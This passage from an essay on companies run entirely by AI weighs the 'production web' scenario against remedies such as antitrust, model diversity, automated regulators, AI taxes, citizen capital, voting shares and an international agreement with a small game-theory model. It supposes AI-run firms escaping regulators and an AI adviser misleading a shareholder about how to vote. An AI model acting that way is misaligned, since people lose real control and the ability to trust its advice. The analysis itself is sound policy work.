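The history is explicitly not a prediction, and part of its timetable has already proved too slow, since AI agents were running real shops by 2026. It differs from Critch's story mainly in that regulators keep up well enough to break up monopolies, and companies continue to serve people. But its reassuring evidence comes from lawsuits, and Critch's companies would also do well by that measure, because their cheap goods make harm so hard to prove. Such a world could be stable, or it could be an early stage of the production web.

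A reader's sequel, posted under *A brief history of the automated corporation*, is bleaker. In it, the law still requires people in certain roles, but these roles give them little control. People go into debt for the qualifications and compete for the jobs, which have no real purpose. They also have to pay for the latest AI, because other companies' AI writes contracts designed to extract as much from them as possible. Those who cannot afford the latest AI use a version that favours whichever advertiser has paid.

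### Remedies for a whole economy

Davis argues in *Beware of the billion dollar business with zero employees* that governments have the tools to prevent the worst results of companies without people, if they choose to use them. Different tools address different dangers, and some that reduce one danger could make another worse.

Breaking up giant AI-run companies would help against the concentration of power that worries Davidson. But in the production web scenario, many companies already compete intensely, and splitting them would create more competitors. Competition law can also stop rival boards from agreeing to slow down. Governments could exempt agreements about human oversight, but companies might then use meetings about safety to fix prices.

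Governments could also encourage companies to use different AI models, as some do in the fictional history. To the extent that the models make different errors, one fault would be less likely to stop thousands of firms at once. But using different models would not preserve human supervision if the market rewards the companies that consult people least, because that pressure applies whichever model a company uses.

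Automated regulators could at least keep up with AI-run companies. In the fictional history, Estonia uses them to inspect these companies far more thoroughly than human officials could. They would need access to the companies' records, including payments in digital currencies. The regulators in Critch's story lose this access. However, officials who cannot follow what the companies are doing may not be able to follow their own AI inspector either. The country would then rely on a second AI system that nobody can check, possibly built on the same model that runs the companies it inspects.

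Taxes and ownership rules are meant to keep money and votes with people. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) recommends taxing the use of AI before governments lose their reasons to care about citizens. It compares a state funded by AI to one funded by oil, which has little need for its people's work. The comparison exaggerates the poverty in Saudi Arabia and Oman, but both countries show that a government with oil money can survive without answering to voters. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that the order of events matters. But a tax would leave people dependent on a state that needs them less, and a later government could keep the money.

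Davidson suggests giving everyone capital instead, paid for by taxes on AI. The law would make people invest it and let them spend only the interest. But if people spent all their interest while other owners reinvested 99% of theirs, people's share of the world's wealth would shrink 10,000-fold as the economy grew 10,000-fold (last row of the earlier table). To avoid this, they would have to reinvest most of the interest or own nearly all the companies from the start. Buying shares may also be difficult. A commenter noted in 2025 that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI.

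People would also need voting shares if they were to control the companies as well as live off them. A shareholder with stakes in a thousand AI-run companies could not study them all, so she would probably ask an AI how to vote. If it misled her, she would still have the right to vote but lose real control over the companies.

All these measures are vulnerable to countries that offer looser rules, which is why Critch's argument leads to international agreement. Davidson thinks the leading powers could sustain one because they would deal with each other repeatedly and could punish cheating. Suppose each country gains c a year from an agreement to restrain its AI-run companies. A country that cheats gains d a year until the other finds out, k years later, and after that neither gains anything. If each country values a dollar next year at δ of a dollar today, cheating does not pay as long as

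δᵏ ≥ 1 − c/d

With a yearly discount factor (δ) of 0.9 and cheating worth twice as much as complying, the agreement survives if countries detect cheating within six years. If cheating is worth five times as much, they have only two years. In a race to develop AI, two years might be enough for the cheater to gain a lead that makes punishment impossible.

Fast detection is hard to arrange. Davidson acknowledges that one country's AI might have to inspect another country's code and training data to be sure that its systems would keep a promise. The second country might refuse unless it trusted the inspecting AI not to pass on its secrets.
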